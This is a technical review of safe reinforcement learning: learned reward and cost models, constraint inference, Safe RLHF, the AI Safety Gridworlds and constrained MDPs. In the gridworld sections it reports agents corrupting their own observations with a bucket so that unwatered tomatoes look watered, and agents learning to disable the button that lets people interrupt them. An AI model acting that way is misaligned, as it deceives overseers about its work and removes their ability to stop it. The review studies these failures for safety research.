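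J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how useful it would be to have someone label the trajectory, p is its probability according to the environment model, and λ sets how realistic it has to be. With λ at zero, the user may see things that could never happen.

Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J, which produce four kinds of query. The first kind shows behaviour for which the current reward model's predictions are most uncertain. In a car racing game, these queries showed the car driving to the edge of the road and slowing down. The second kind shows behaviour with the highest predicted reward, to expose mistakes that the agent would later exploit. In a simple navigation task, the early reward model wrongly predicted a higher reward for going past the goal than for reaching it. These queries revealed the error, and the user's labels corrected it. The third kind shows behaviour with the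 lowest predicted reward, which the model treats as dangerous, such as the car heading straight for the grass. The fourth kind shows behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled so far.

The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and four neural networks learn to predict the labels. Together they form an ensemble. They start from different random settings, so they tend to disagree where they have few labels to go on, and the algorithm uses their disagreement as its measure of uncertainty. The predicted reward comes from their average:

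R̂ = p(good) R_good + p(neutral) R_neutral + p(unsafe) R_unsafe

The user decides which states are unsafe, but the researchers decide how much that matters by choosing the three constants. In the navigation task, they set the constants for good, neutral and unsafe states to 1, 0 and −10. A step that is 90% likely to be good and 10% likely to be unsafe then scores 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the agent prefers a neutral step, which scores 0. In the racing game, they chose 10, 0 and −1 so that the car would not be too cautious. A step that is 90% likely to be unsafe and 10% likely to be good then scores 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the agent prefers it to a neutral one.

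The cycle of queries and labels continues until the user is satisfied with the reward model. The agent acts in the real environment only after this, using a planner. At each step, it uses the environment model to predict the results of different action sequences, takes the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted reward, and plans again from the state it reaches.

### Two simple tests

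Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users, programs that labelled each step according to the true reward. In the navigation task, the agent moves around a square that contains a goal and a trap. It trains from one corner and is tested from the opposite corner, with the trap in its way. Two comparison methods, which asked for labels only on real behaviour, never came across the trap in training. In the test they never reached the goal and ended up in the trap about 75% of the time. ReQueST identified every unsafe state and its agent never entered the trap, although a chart published by Leike and Reddy shows it reaching the goal in only about 60 to 80% of attempts.

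The researchers set up the task to favour ReQueST. They programmed the rules of movement by hand, so the agent did not have to learn a model of its environment. They also set λ to zero, which let the algorithm query any point on the map, regardless of how the agent might have got there. When the agents were tested from the corner where they had trained, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse.

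The car racing game was harder because the method had to learn its environment model from images. ReQueST's score peaked at around 1,700, while the comparison methods stayed below 1,000. Leaving out the queries with the lowest predicted reward reduced performance more than leaving out any other kind, since the agent otherwise saw few examples of going off the road. But the environment model was trained on recordings of a car driving at random, which may well leave the road, so the researchers had allowed real danger before the method could simulate it safely. Reddy and colleagues reply that one environment model can serve many tasks, which spreads the effort of building it, and that the recordings could come from people behaving safely.

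### Real people and a real edge

Rahtz and colleagues tried the second of these ideas with paid contractors instead of simulated users. Their agent moves through a three-dimensional arena, seen in first person, and tries to eat three apples. One apple is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version, the arena has no walls and the agent can fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors spent eight hours each walking around the arena, with instructions to explore it thoroughly without falling off. Their 160 hours produced about 15,000 recordings, which were used to train the environment model. The ratings took 10 more hours. For each imaginary clip, a contractor drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to its lowest value if the agent got too close to the edge. The contractors drew 700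 curves, 500 for random behaviour and 200 for behaviour that the reward model rated very high or very low.

An ordinary learning algorithm eventually ate all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. The ReQueST agent ate two apples on average, and its training involved between 3 and 20 times fewer falls, all of them contractors' mistakes during the recordings. Rahtz and colleagues then removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the process with new ratings. The new agent was about as safe as the old one, so an agent can learn to avoid falling over an edge even when its data contains no falls.

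A simpler rating scheme, with only the labels good, neutral and unsafe, did much worse. The agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten.

In another version of the arena, the distance between two red blocks sets the agent's reward. The ordinary agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high for the rest of the episode, and hardly learned the task. Only the ReQueST agents could do the task, because their rewards came mainly from a model of people's ratings. However, they touched the blocks more often than other ReQueST agents fell off the edge, especially in small arenas where the blocks were hard to avoid.

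Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that their method is far from working on a real robot. The environment model was blurry, and apples sometimes appeared and disappeared. Planning was slow, so a 900-step episode that lasts about 15 seconds when a person plays it took the agent about 15 minutes on 50 machines. A more serious problem for safety is that the team couldn't judge a reward model well enough from its ratings, so they chose its settings by testing agents in the "real" arena, which nobody could do safely with a real cliff.

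The experiments also don't test the first part of the case for human judgement, that people can recognise a harm nobody had thought to define. Saunders and colleagues decided in advance what would count as a catastrophe, and Rahtz and colleagues told their contractors to give the lowest rating whenever the agent came too close to the edge or a block. In both studies people applied a known rule to pictures, which is useful because a rule like "too close to the edge" is hard to write in terms of pixels.

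### Less labour, and what remains

ReQueST removes the danger of exploring, but it needs good recordings, which are hard to make for some tasks. Many people can walk around a virtual arena, but few can safely fly a helicopter, and fewer can fly one upside down. The recordings also need to include nearly unsafe states, so that people can mark them as a warning. Some accidents happen without passing through such a state. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where the cup is safe until the gripper opens. They suggest practising with plastic cups, in the hope that the environment model will generalise to porcelain ones.

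*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) presents DROPJ, a successor to ReQueST that aims to reduce the human time and computation required. The paper criticizes ReQueST for keeping users in a long loop, waiting while the computer works out each new batch of queries. In DROPJ, the user plays inside the learned simulator for a few minutes, crashing as often as they like. The software cuts the session into clips and shows them in pairs, and the user picks the better clip in each pair and gives a reason.

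The reason changes how much the choice counts. The reward model predicts that a person will prefer clip A to clip B with probability

exp(R_A) / ( exp(R_A) + exp(R_B) )

where R_A and R_B are the total rewards it gives the clips. Suppose the user prefers A because it makes better progress. The training label might then be 0.75, which the model matches exactly when A's reward is ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than B's. If the user prefers A because B is unsafe, the label is 1, and training keeps pushing the two rewards further apart. This resembles the explanations that Saunders and colleagues had suggested in 2017.

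Kazantzidis and colleagues tested the method with real users on the racing game and on a harder version with potholes and other cars. They report that letting the user play greatly reduced the computation, and that the reasons could make the deployed agent significantly safer. However, stressing one kind of danger could reduce performance somewhat or make the agent worse at avoiding another kind. The method also still needs real recordings. Racing games need relatively few, but V-JEPA 2, which the paper mentions as a leading environment model, learned from over a million hours of video and then also needed data from real robots.

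Other recent work returns to having people watch a real robot and take over its controls. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) automates most of those takeovers with a learned module that steers the robot back towards a promising state. In tests on a robot arm with five tasks, including inserting a memory chip and folding a towel, the module cut the share of training steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%. The final success rate rose from 81% to 88%, but with 20 trials per task, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

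This saves a lot of labour, but very little of that labour is safety work. The module steps in when the robot's estimated progress has stalled for a while, so it would not step in if the robot were wiping a whiteboard at a steady pace with somebody's hand in the way. Deng and colleagues say they are targeting attempts that are harmless but making no progress, which they consider the main drain on the overseer's time. A follow-up, *UniIntervene++* (2026), trains the module alongside the robot's policy and keeps human takeover as the safety backstop, so someone presumably still has to stand near the controls.

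The overseers in these systems also intervene when there is no danger. In a study in *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and were told to step in when it was failing or making too little progress. They tended to step in when it stalled, and their action was better than the robot's in only about 52 to 70% of corrections. Partly for this reason, newer methods such as *OHP-RL* (2026) use interventions to nudge the policy rather than as demonstrations to copy.

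The Blocker in HIRL could treat every block as a sign of danger because its overseers blocked only dangerous actions. In the newer systems, an overseer might take over because the arm was about to hit someone, or because it had spent ten seconds fumbling with a test tube. A classifier trained on these takeovers would stop slow robots as well as dangerous ones. Asking overseers for a reason, as Kazantzidis and colleagues do, would separate the two cases but take a little more of their time.

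## Safety inferred from demonstrations and sparse labels

A designer can keep the constrained MDP, with its separate reward, cost and limit, but have an algorithm learn the cost function from people. They might demonstrate the task, mark some episodes as unsafe or press a stop button. The learned constraint can be a cost function or a set of forbidden states, and the usual algorithms for constrained MDPs can then use it.

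In a post on surgical robots, Beuret (2025) argues that constraints are often easier to learn than rewards. Surgeons have different styles, and a learned reward has to account for all these differences, while a constraint only has to capture the limits that every surgeon respects. Hospitals also have a growing number of recorded operations, most of them safe and few labelled.

### What a detour reveals

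If people who know a place pass up a shorter route, something on that route is probably forbidden. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a calculation. Their algorithm starts with a reward function, such as minus the distance walked, and a model of the environment that leaves out the constraints. It assumes that people usually, but not always, choose routes with high rewards, so that the probability of a route ξ is

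P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

where R(ξ) is the route's total reward and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all permitted routes. A new constraint removes some routes from the sum, which makes every remaining route more probable. The best explanation is therefore the constraint that removes the most probability without removing any route that somebody took.

Suppose two routes lead from a gate to a door. The short one crosses a lawn and a flower bed and has a reward of −2. The long one follows a gravel path and has a reward of −4. With no constraint, a walker takes the long route with probability e⁻⁴ / (e⁻² + e⁻⁴), or about 12%. If the short route is forbidden, the probability is 100%. A walker taking the gravel path is therefore about eight times as likely with the constraint as without it, and three walkers in a row taking it is about 590 times as likely.

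Walkers who keep to the gravel don't show what is wrong with the short route across the lawn and flower bed. A ban on the lawn, the flower bed or both would explain their choice equally well, and seeing more people take the gravel wouldn't help to choose between these explanations. Someone who crossed the lawn but went around the flower bed would rule out a ban on the lawn.

Without some restriction, the constraints that best match the demonstrations always forbid everything that nobody demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one simple constraint at a time and stopping when the next one would barely improve the match with the demonstrations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another safeguard, a penalty on the size of the constraint set.

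In one test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm had already learned a reward from people who crossed the same space when it was empty. It correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle but also marked three free squares as forbidden.

The method can detect a rule only if the demonstrators had some reason to break it. In a simulated grid, the goal was to the right of the start, and one of the forbidden actions was a diagonal move up and to the left. The algorithm did not find this rule even with 100 demonstrations, because an agent heading right would hardly ever make that move. This gap may not matter for an agent that copies the demonstrators, but an agent that explores by picking among the eight moves at random will make the forbidden move one time in eight.

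Every demonstration must also be free of violations. If a single walker steps on the flower bed, the algorithm can no longer infer that stepping there is forbidden.

### From a labelled episode to a cost for each step

Good demonstrations are hard to get when a robot's body is very different from a person's. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) introduces reinforcement learning from safety feedback (RLSF), in which an evaluator judges the agent's behavior instead. After the agent acts for a batch of episodes, the evaluator marks each segment of an episode as unsafe if anything in it was unsafe. A segment can be a whole episode, so one label may cover 1,000 steps. RLSF assumes that the designer has already set the limit on total cost and that each step costs either 0 or 1.

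The algorithm then has to work out which steps were to blame. In principle, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities that its steps are safe. But even if each of 1,000 steps is 99% likely to be safe, the product is only about 0.00004, and numbers that small make training unstable. RLSF therefore uses a cruder rule. It gives every step the label of its segment and estimates the probability that a step is safe as

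p = g / (g + b)

where g and b measure how often that state and action occur in safe and unsafe segments. A step counts as unsafe if p is below one half.

Suppose an evaluator labels 100 episodes of the robot by the ledge, 40 of them as unsafe. Stepping over the edge occurs only in unsafe episodes, so its p is 0. The robot's first step along the path occurs in all 100, so its p is 0.6, and the rule correctly counts it as safe. But if the robot had fallen in 70 episodes, the first step would have a p of 0.3 and would count as unsafe.

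Errors of this kind make the agent too careful. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy that meets the limit under the learned cost also meets it under the true cost. The proof assumes correct labels for every state, so it guarantees nothing about states the agent has not yet visited. Where the learned cost is too high, the agent stays away and collects no labels that would lower it. A cost that is too low is corrected only after the agent has entered the state and an evaluator has seen the resulting harm.

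To reduce labeling, RLSF shows the evaluator only episodes with enough unfamiliar states. On 11 standard simulated tasks, it used about 650 to 7,900 episodes. In seven of them, it reached roughly 80% or more of the performance of the best PPO-Lagrangian run, which had access to the true costs.

The number of episodes understates the labelling work. In tasks with small obstacles, the robot touches them so briefly that Chirra and colleagues labelled every step separately. The Point robot's goal task required nearly eight million labels. The overseers in the Pong experiment by Saunders and colleagues worked at 0.8 seconds per label, and at that pace one person would need about 73 days without a break. Chirra and colleagues instead generated the labels with a script that read the true cost function. They also labelled single steps in their driving tasks, because the untrained agent drove so dangerously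 that every long segment would have been unsafe.

In a test that is more encouraging for safe exploration, they learned costs with the simple Point robot and transferred them to the four-legged Doggo. On the goal task, with a cost limit of 40, Doggo's average cost was about 37 with the transferred costs and 41 with the true ones, although its return was somewhat lower with the transferred costs. Researchers could perhaps use a cheap robot to learn about dangers before training an expensive one. However, the expensive robot would have to use the learned costs to avoid danger from its first step, which PPO-Lagrangian does not do.

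### When the limit is unknown too

Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, do not assume that the designer knows the safety limit. Their method, TraCeS, uses only labels of safe or unsafe for an episode or part of one to infer how much harm the evaluator tolerates.

Let Pₜ be the estimated probability that the evaluator would call the episode safe up to step t. Step t gets the score Pₜ / Pₜ₋₁. A step that lowers the estimate from 0.9 to 0.45 scores 0.5, and a step that leaves it unchanged scores 1. The scores multiply to give the probability for the whole episode, so the algorithm can learn them from labels on whole episodes. No score can exceed 1, so later good behaviour can't make up for earlier harm.

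The agent then maximises reward while keeping the expected sum of the logarithms of its scores above log 0.9. Ignoring discounting, this ensures that at least 90% of its episodes are safe if the model's estimates are right.

A step's score depends on the steps before it. The true limit in the tests was 25, and the blame usually peaked when the total cost reached that limit. The collision that brought the total to the limit therefore got more blame than most of the earlier ones, which makes sense if the evaluator objects only to the total being too high.

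Low and Kumar compared the two methods on eight tasks. The table shows four of the tasks, with the final policy's average reward and cost, and the number of episodes labelled during training.

| Task | RLSF reward | RLSF cost | RLSF labels | TraCeS reward | TraCeS cost | TraCeS labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 41.9 | 1.6 | 3,244 | 43.2 | 16.2 | 5,830 |
| CarCircle1 | 14.3 | 33.8 | 7,479 | 17.4 | 11.3 | 4,005 |
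| HalfCheetah | 2,469 | 0.5 | 4,349 | 2,373 | 22.4 | 2,749 |
| Walker2d | 2,798 | 0.3 | 15,227 | 2,211 | 24.1 | 5,735 |

TraCeS needed fewer labels than RLSF in six of the eight tasks, and its average cost was below 25 in all 12 tasks on which Low and Kumar tested it. RLSF exceeded the cost limit in CarCircle1 even though it was given the limit. But in Walker2d, RLSF earned more reward than TraCeS, with a cost near zero.

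Before the comparison, Low and Kumar trained both methods' safety models on existing recordings, bringing their own to about 95% accuracy, so the agent had some warning of danger from its first step. But a model learns to tell safe behaviour from unsafe behaviour most easily from recordings in which an earlier agent behaved unsafely. A script again supplied the labels, so neither study tests whether people would label episodes consistently.

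### Stop signals and written rules

A person who presses a stop button usually does so before anything bad has happened, so the agent's current state may be harmless. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, allow for this by modelling the probability of a stop in state s as

P(stop | s, π) = 1 − exp( −α E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] )

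The sum is the discounted danger ahead if the agent continues with its policy π, and α and γ describe how cautious the teacher is. With α = 1 and γ = 0.8, the teacher stops the agent with probability 28% when a single hazard with a cost of 1 is five steps away, and 55% when it is one step away. The agent estimates where the hazards are from both the stops and the stretches without any.

To check the formula, Poletti and colleagues asked 100 volunteers to watch videos of a simulated robot and report when they would stop it. They compared the answers with the formula's predictions for four videos, and in three the typical answer was close to the prediction for at least one value of γ. This is a lenient test, because the researchers tried several values and the best one could differ between videos.

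In the learning experiment, a simulated teacher gave the feedback. The agent had already trained for 500 epochs to reach its goal as fast as possible, without regard for hazards. The safety feedback therefore began after the period when the agent had the least information about its surroundings.

People also express safety rules in words, such as "do not reveal private data". In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) note that earlier work turns written rules into cost functions. They aim instead to learn the rules from examples of good and bad behaviour.

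In their much more modest experiment, an agent reads its position as a sentence and has to cross a 5-by-5 grid without entering a danger zone. The version built on DistilBERT, a small language model, had no violations but reached the goal in only 20% of attempts. With a hand-written constraint, the same model succeeded in 90% of attempts and averaged 0.08 violations per episode before the researchers added a second danger zone. The simpler version learned a table of danger estimates, one for each move in each room. The main attraction of using natural language is that people can read a rule and correct its wording, which they couldn't do with such a table.

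### Evidence that is already there

A designer's reward function is evidence about what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as a stand-in for the true one. It assumes, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, that designers tend to choose a reward because it produces good behaviour in the training environment. The written reward is therefore weak evidence about anything absent from that environment.

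In the 2017 paper's example, Alice programs a robot called Rob to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her training map has no lava, so Rob would have behaved equally well there whatever reward she assigned to lava. When Rob meets lava on a new map, it considers a range of possible true rewards, in which lava may be harmless or disastrous.

Suppose each step subtracts 1 point, and Rob can reach the target in 4 steps through the lava or 8 steps around it. The short route scores −4 if lava is harmless and −104 if entering it loses 100 points. The long route scores −8 either way. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes one cautious rule, which is to choose the plan with the highest worst-case score. Under this rule, Rob goes around the lava. In the 2017 tests, this kind of planning avoided lava even when Alice had not given Rob a specific way to detect it.

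Rob is therefore safe before it has touched lava, and nobody has to label lava as dangerous. This is an advantage over methods that learn from the agent's own mistakes. But the same caution would keep Rob off a harmless carpet that was missing from the training map, and if Rob never steps on the carpet, it can't learn from experience that the carpet is harmless.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah and colleagues, 2019) points out that the environment an agent starts in is also evidence of what people care about, because people have usually been acting there before the agent arrives. Suppose an intact vase stands in the middle of a room that people have crossed 20 times, and each careless crossing has a 10% chance of breaking it. The vase would have survived with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%, if nobody cared about it, and would almost certainly be intact if everyone was careful.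 An agent that started with even odds should now be about 89% confident that people care about the vase. The carpet would look much the same whether or not people cared about it, so the agent learns very little from it.

This could help distinguish the changes that matter from the ones that don't, a problem that relative reachability left open. But Shah and colleagues tested their algorithm only in small proof-of-concept environments. It has to consider every history that could have led to the present state, which is practical only in small grids. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) instead uses neural networks to simulate human actions backwards in time. Its agent reproduced a skill in a physics simulator from a single snapshot, although this tested learning what to do rather than what to avoid. A tidy room also offers little evidence about harms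 that leave no trace, such as frightening a child.

### Separate reward and cost models for a language model

Researchers now train language models with learned costs too. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses with high predicted reward. A single reward has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai and colleagues, 2023) trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harm. The language model then maximises its expected reward under a limit on its expected cost. An adjustable Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit, and another term keeps the language model close to its original version.

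Comparisons alone do not show where the limit should be. Costs of 3 and 1 predict the same choices as costs of −1 and −3, because the predictions depend only on the difference. People therefore also label each response as safe or unsafe. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes how training pushes the cost above zero for unsafe responses and below zero for safe ones, so that zero marks the limit.

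However, negative costs make a limit on the average even weaker, because very safe responses can offset dangerous ones. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 have an average cost of zero.

*BeaverTails* (2023) reports that Safe RLHF lowered the costs of a small language model's responses to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. These costs came from a learned cost model, so this result alone does not show that people would find the responses less harmful. Chua and colleagues cite other evidence that Safe RLHF reduces harmful output more than ordinary RLHF does, without a large loss of helpfulness.

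Safe RLHF has had many successors, but none has clearly replaced it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that handle images as well as text, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several others:

- HC-RLHF replaces the limit on expected cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence.
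- RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, which addresses the problem with averages most directly.
- SafeDPO solves the constrained problem with supervised learning, which is simpler than reinforcement learning.
- LARA, the 2026 paper's own method, leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model is writing.

Safe exploration matters little in any of this work. A dangerous response during training normally does no harm because no user reads it or acts on it, whereas a robot's dangerous action does harm immediately.

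### Learning the constraint before the agent acts

A learned constraint can protect an agent during its first exploration only if the training data come from outside that exploration. RLSF cannot provide this protection when it starts from scratch, because its labels describe what the agent has already done. Demonstrations, recordings and the designer's reward can all be sources of outside data.

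Beuret aims to give a surgical robot its safety constraint before it moves. As in ReQueST, the first step is to learn an environment model from recordings, here of surgical operations. Experts then judge which of two recorded trajectories is safer. They can do this even when both are safe, so nobody has to make a dangerous mistake to provide an example. Several cost models are trained on these judgements, and the robot practises in the environment model, with few or no real trials.

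For each predicted state, the robot uses the highest of the models' cost estimates. If three models predict 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the robot uses 0.9, which makes it more cautious where the models disagree.

Beuret's main concern is that the learned cost may be too low in states that none of the recordings include. Taking the highest estimate helps only if at least one model predicts a high cost. If all three models predict 0.1 for a movement that would cut an artery, the robot will treat the movement as safe. Beuret suggests using larger and more varied datasets, and has not yet tested the approach with preferences from real surgeons.

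## Why unsafe states are hard to write down

A designer who wants to stop a surgical robot from cutting an artery could write that rule down instead of hoping that a cost model learns it from recordings. People who set limits or build shields assume that a designer can say in advance what an agent must avoid, but people who rely on an overseer doubt this.

The designer may forget a hazard, leave out the circumstances that make an action harmful, depend on sensors that misread those circumstances, choose the wrong limit, or want something the formal language cannot express. Some of these problems are much worse than others, and they have different remedies.

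### Hazards that nobody listed

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of small test environments, each a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells. The agent learns from a visible reward, usually losing 1 point per step and gaining 50 for reaching a goal. A hidden performance function scores what the designers actually want. Leike and colleagues call it a specification problem when the two functions differ and a robustness problem when they are the same.

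In the side-effects environment, a box blocks the agent's path. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it will stay permanently, or take a slightly longer route that pushes it sideways, so that the agent could later push it back. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses this grid, reports that the direct route earns a reward of 45 and the detour earns 43, and that the hidden function subtracts 10 for a box in a corner. Under the hidden function, the direct route therefore scores 35 and the detour still scores 43. Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to collect a high reward and ignored what happened to the box.

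The suite's safe exploration environment is an island where a robot has to reach a goal without touching the water, which would break it. Here the designers did write a safety specification. At every step the agent receives its distance from the nearest water, and it must keep this distance above zero even while learning. An agent that starts away from the shore and steps back whenever the distance falls to 1 never enters the water. A2C and Rainbow both learned to reach the goal, but they stepped into the water more than 100 times because neither algorithm uses the distance.

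A better algorithm would solve the island but not the box. An agent that breaks down in the water loses reward and learns to avoid water, but it gets no sign that anything went wrong when it pushes the box into the corner. Leike and colleagues therefore suggest giving priority to problems like the box.

The designer could add a rule about the box, but a real robot carrying a box across a room should also avoid breaking a vase, scratching the furniture and bumping into people. Leike and colleagues call writing all such rules labour-intensive and brittle. Their own performance functions have the same problem on a small scale, since each fits one grid and may not work for another version of the same task. The objection that constraints only move the alignment problem around is strongest when the rules are this hard to write.

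The best response to this difficulty is to list what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. A warehouse robot that may drive only in marked lanes will not break a vase in the office, even if nobody thought of the vase. Safe sets work the same way, because a state stays off limits until the algorithm has certified it. However, the robot can't do anything useful that its designer didn't foresee, and a hazard can still appear inside a lane. The approach suits warehouses but is a poor choice for homes.

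Leike and colleagues hoped instead for a general heuristic against side effects, and Krakovna, Turner and their respective colleagues later developed such heuristics. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) posed the problem in larger environments with more complicated dynamics. Its agents did their tasks well but tended to cause large side effects, and a very simple penalty on their impact made them safe only in limited scenarios.

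### The same action in different circumstances

A demolition robot that knocks down a wall is doing its job if the owner has signed the contract and the building is empty, but not if it has come to the wrong address. A list of unsafe states can tell these cases apart only if the state includes the contract, the address and whether anyone is inside.

The list then grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no facts about a building give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. Moldovan and Abbeel showed that safety is a property of whole policies, so labels on single states can fail even without this complication.

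One of the gridworlds leaves the workers whom the agent could hit out of the state. The agent moves through a warehouse corridor, where people often need to switch it off to protect those workers. The grid shows only a cell that has a 50% chance of freezing the agent for the rest of the episode, and a button that disables this. By the step counts in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, the direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 if the agent gets through. If the cell freezes the agent, it loses a point for each of the episode's 100 steps, so the direct route earns (42 − 100) / 2 = −29 on average. The route past the button takes 12 steps and earns 38 every time. A2C learned to press the button, which earns the most reward on average. With real workers in the corridor, it could have run into them. Interruptions do not bias the way Rainbow learns, and it did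 not press the button.

Written rules can still cover many situations, because a rule needs to mention only the circumstances that matter. "Do not knock down a wall unless the work order matches the address" is one example. A person on the spot can also supply a rule. *From Words to Safety* (2025) describes a robot navigation system that takes a restriction in ordinary language, uses templates to turn it into a formal constraint while the robot is running, and enforces it with a safety filter. This should work well for restrictions that people think to mention, but they rarely mention the ones they take for granted, such as not driving over a sleeping dog.

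### Rules that depend on sensors

A robot might be given the rule "within 2 metres of a person, move no faster than 0.25 metres per second". It can read its speed from its motors, but it has to detect people in camera images, usually with a neural network trained on labelled examples. The written rule therefore depends on a learned component, and a proof that the robot follows the rule covers only the people the network detects. If the network misses one person in 1,000 and the robot passes 500 people a day, the robot may break the rule about once every two days without recording any violations in its logs.

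A shield can similarly fail if the model it relies on is inaccurate. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that an accurate model is hard to provide when the robot's task involves a lot of physical contact.

A learning agent can corrupt its own observations if doing so earns it more reward. In another gridworld, the agent waters tomatoes, each of which has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, and the reward counts the tomatoes that look watered. If the agent walks to a certain cell, it puts a bucket over its head that makes every tomato look watered. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to do this instead of watering the tomatoes. A cost function that counts the people in the camera's view has the same weakness, because a robot that backs into people while its camera faces a wall incurs no cost. Leike and colleagues point to methods that let an agent learn about each state from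 several sources, so it can detect and discard corrupted observations.

Engineers often avoid the problem by choosing a rule that a simpler sensor can check. A light curtain, for example, is a row of beams across the entrance to a machine, and the machine stops when anything breaks a beam. Because the light curtain can't distinguish a person from a cardboard box, the machine will sometimes stop for a box. This slightly reduces output, but nobody's safety depends on a program that recognises people. A robot that helps patients out of bed can't use this solution, because it has to touch people and must distinguish a firm grip from a harmful one.

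### How much risk to accept

Suppose a hospital accepts a chance of 1 in 10,000 that a delivery robot bumps into somebody on any one trip. A robot that makes 300 trips a day would then bump into somebody about once a month. A hundred such robots would cause about three bumps a day, although each robot is still within its limit. The right limit depends on the number of robots, how hard they hit people and how much patients gain from faster deliveries. People who agree on these facts may still disagree about the limit.

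The hidden function in the box environment contains a choice of this kind. It subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall, while an agent that stands still for the whole episode loses 100 points, so pushing the box into a corner scores far better than doing nothing. That ranking is reasonable for a box, but most designers would reverse it if the box were a person.

However, an overseer who blocks dangerous actions without a written limit still has some acceptable level of risk in mind. That level may drift over a long day, and nobody else can inspect or dispute it as they could a published number.

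Aviation has agreed on a numerical safety limit. Regulators expect any failure that would bring down a large airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can show that a design meets this limit because they know how often its parts fail and how the parts back each other up. For a learned policy, they would have to rely much more on testing, and they would need about three billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident that the policy meets the limit.

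### Tasks that no reward can express

A designer may know exactly what is safe and still be unable to express it as a reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. A designer might describe a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. Abel and colleagues prove that, for each type of description, there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward gives the learning agent the right preferences.

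In one of their examples, there are two states and two actions, and Bob must choose a different action in each state. A safety version might have a robot that visits two valves in turn and has to open exactly one of them, because the tank bursts if both stay shut and drains if both are open. Suppose the robot earns a for opening the first valve and b for leaving it shut, and c for opening the second and d for leaving it shut. The four plans then earn:

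- open only the first valve (safe): a + d
- open only the second valve (safe): b + c
- open both (unsafe): a + c
- open neither (unsafe): b + d

The rewards for the two safe plans add up to a + b + c + d, as do the rewards for the two unsafe plans. The designer therefore can't choose numbers that give both safe plans more reward than both unsafe ones. This problem goes away if the state at the second valve includes what the robot did at the first.

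Such tasks are common, at least in small artificial environments. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, mostly for environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that, for any finite environment, finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

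The algorithm needs a full description of the environment, which designers of exploring agents usually lack. A further theorem shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having a single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face may therefore have no correct reward to write.

### Whether limits add anything to rewards

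According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. If so, a constrained MDP is only a convenient way of writing what a reward could express.

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, argues that adding a weighted bonus to the reward cannot always replace a constraint. His simplest example amounts to a robot that chooses between a shortcut and a longer route. The robot earns one point less on the longer route but must take it on at least half of its trips. The best policy that follows this rule is to toss a coin. Suppose the designer replaces the rule with a bonus of λ for the longer route. The robot then always takes the shortcut if λ is below 1 and never takes it if λ is above 1. If λ is exactly 1, the coin toss is one of the best policies, but so is always taking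 the shortcut, which breaks the rule. Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the idea that choosing the right weight would be enough.

The Lagrangian method avoids this by continuing to adjust λ. Szepesvári argues that λ has to adjust faster than the policy. In his simulation of the example, the policy then settles at one half. When λ adjusts more slowly than the policy, the policy keeps swinging between always and never. He says that nearly all the papers on constrained MDPs that use two speeds make λ the slower one. This may be one reason costs oscillate so much in Lagrangian training.

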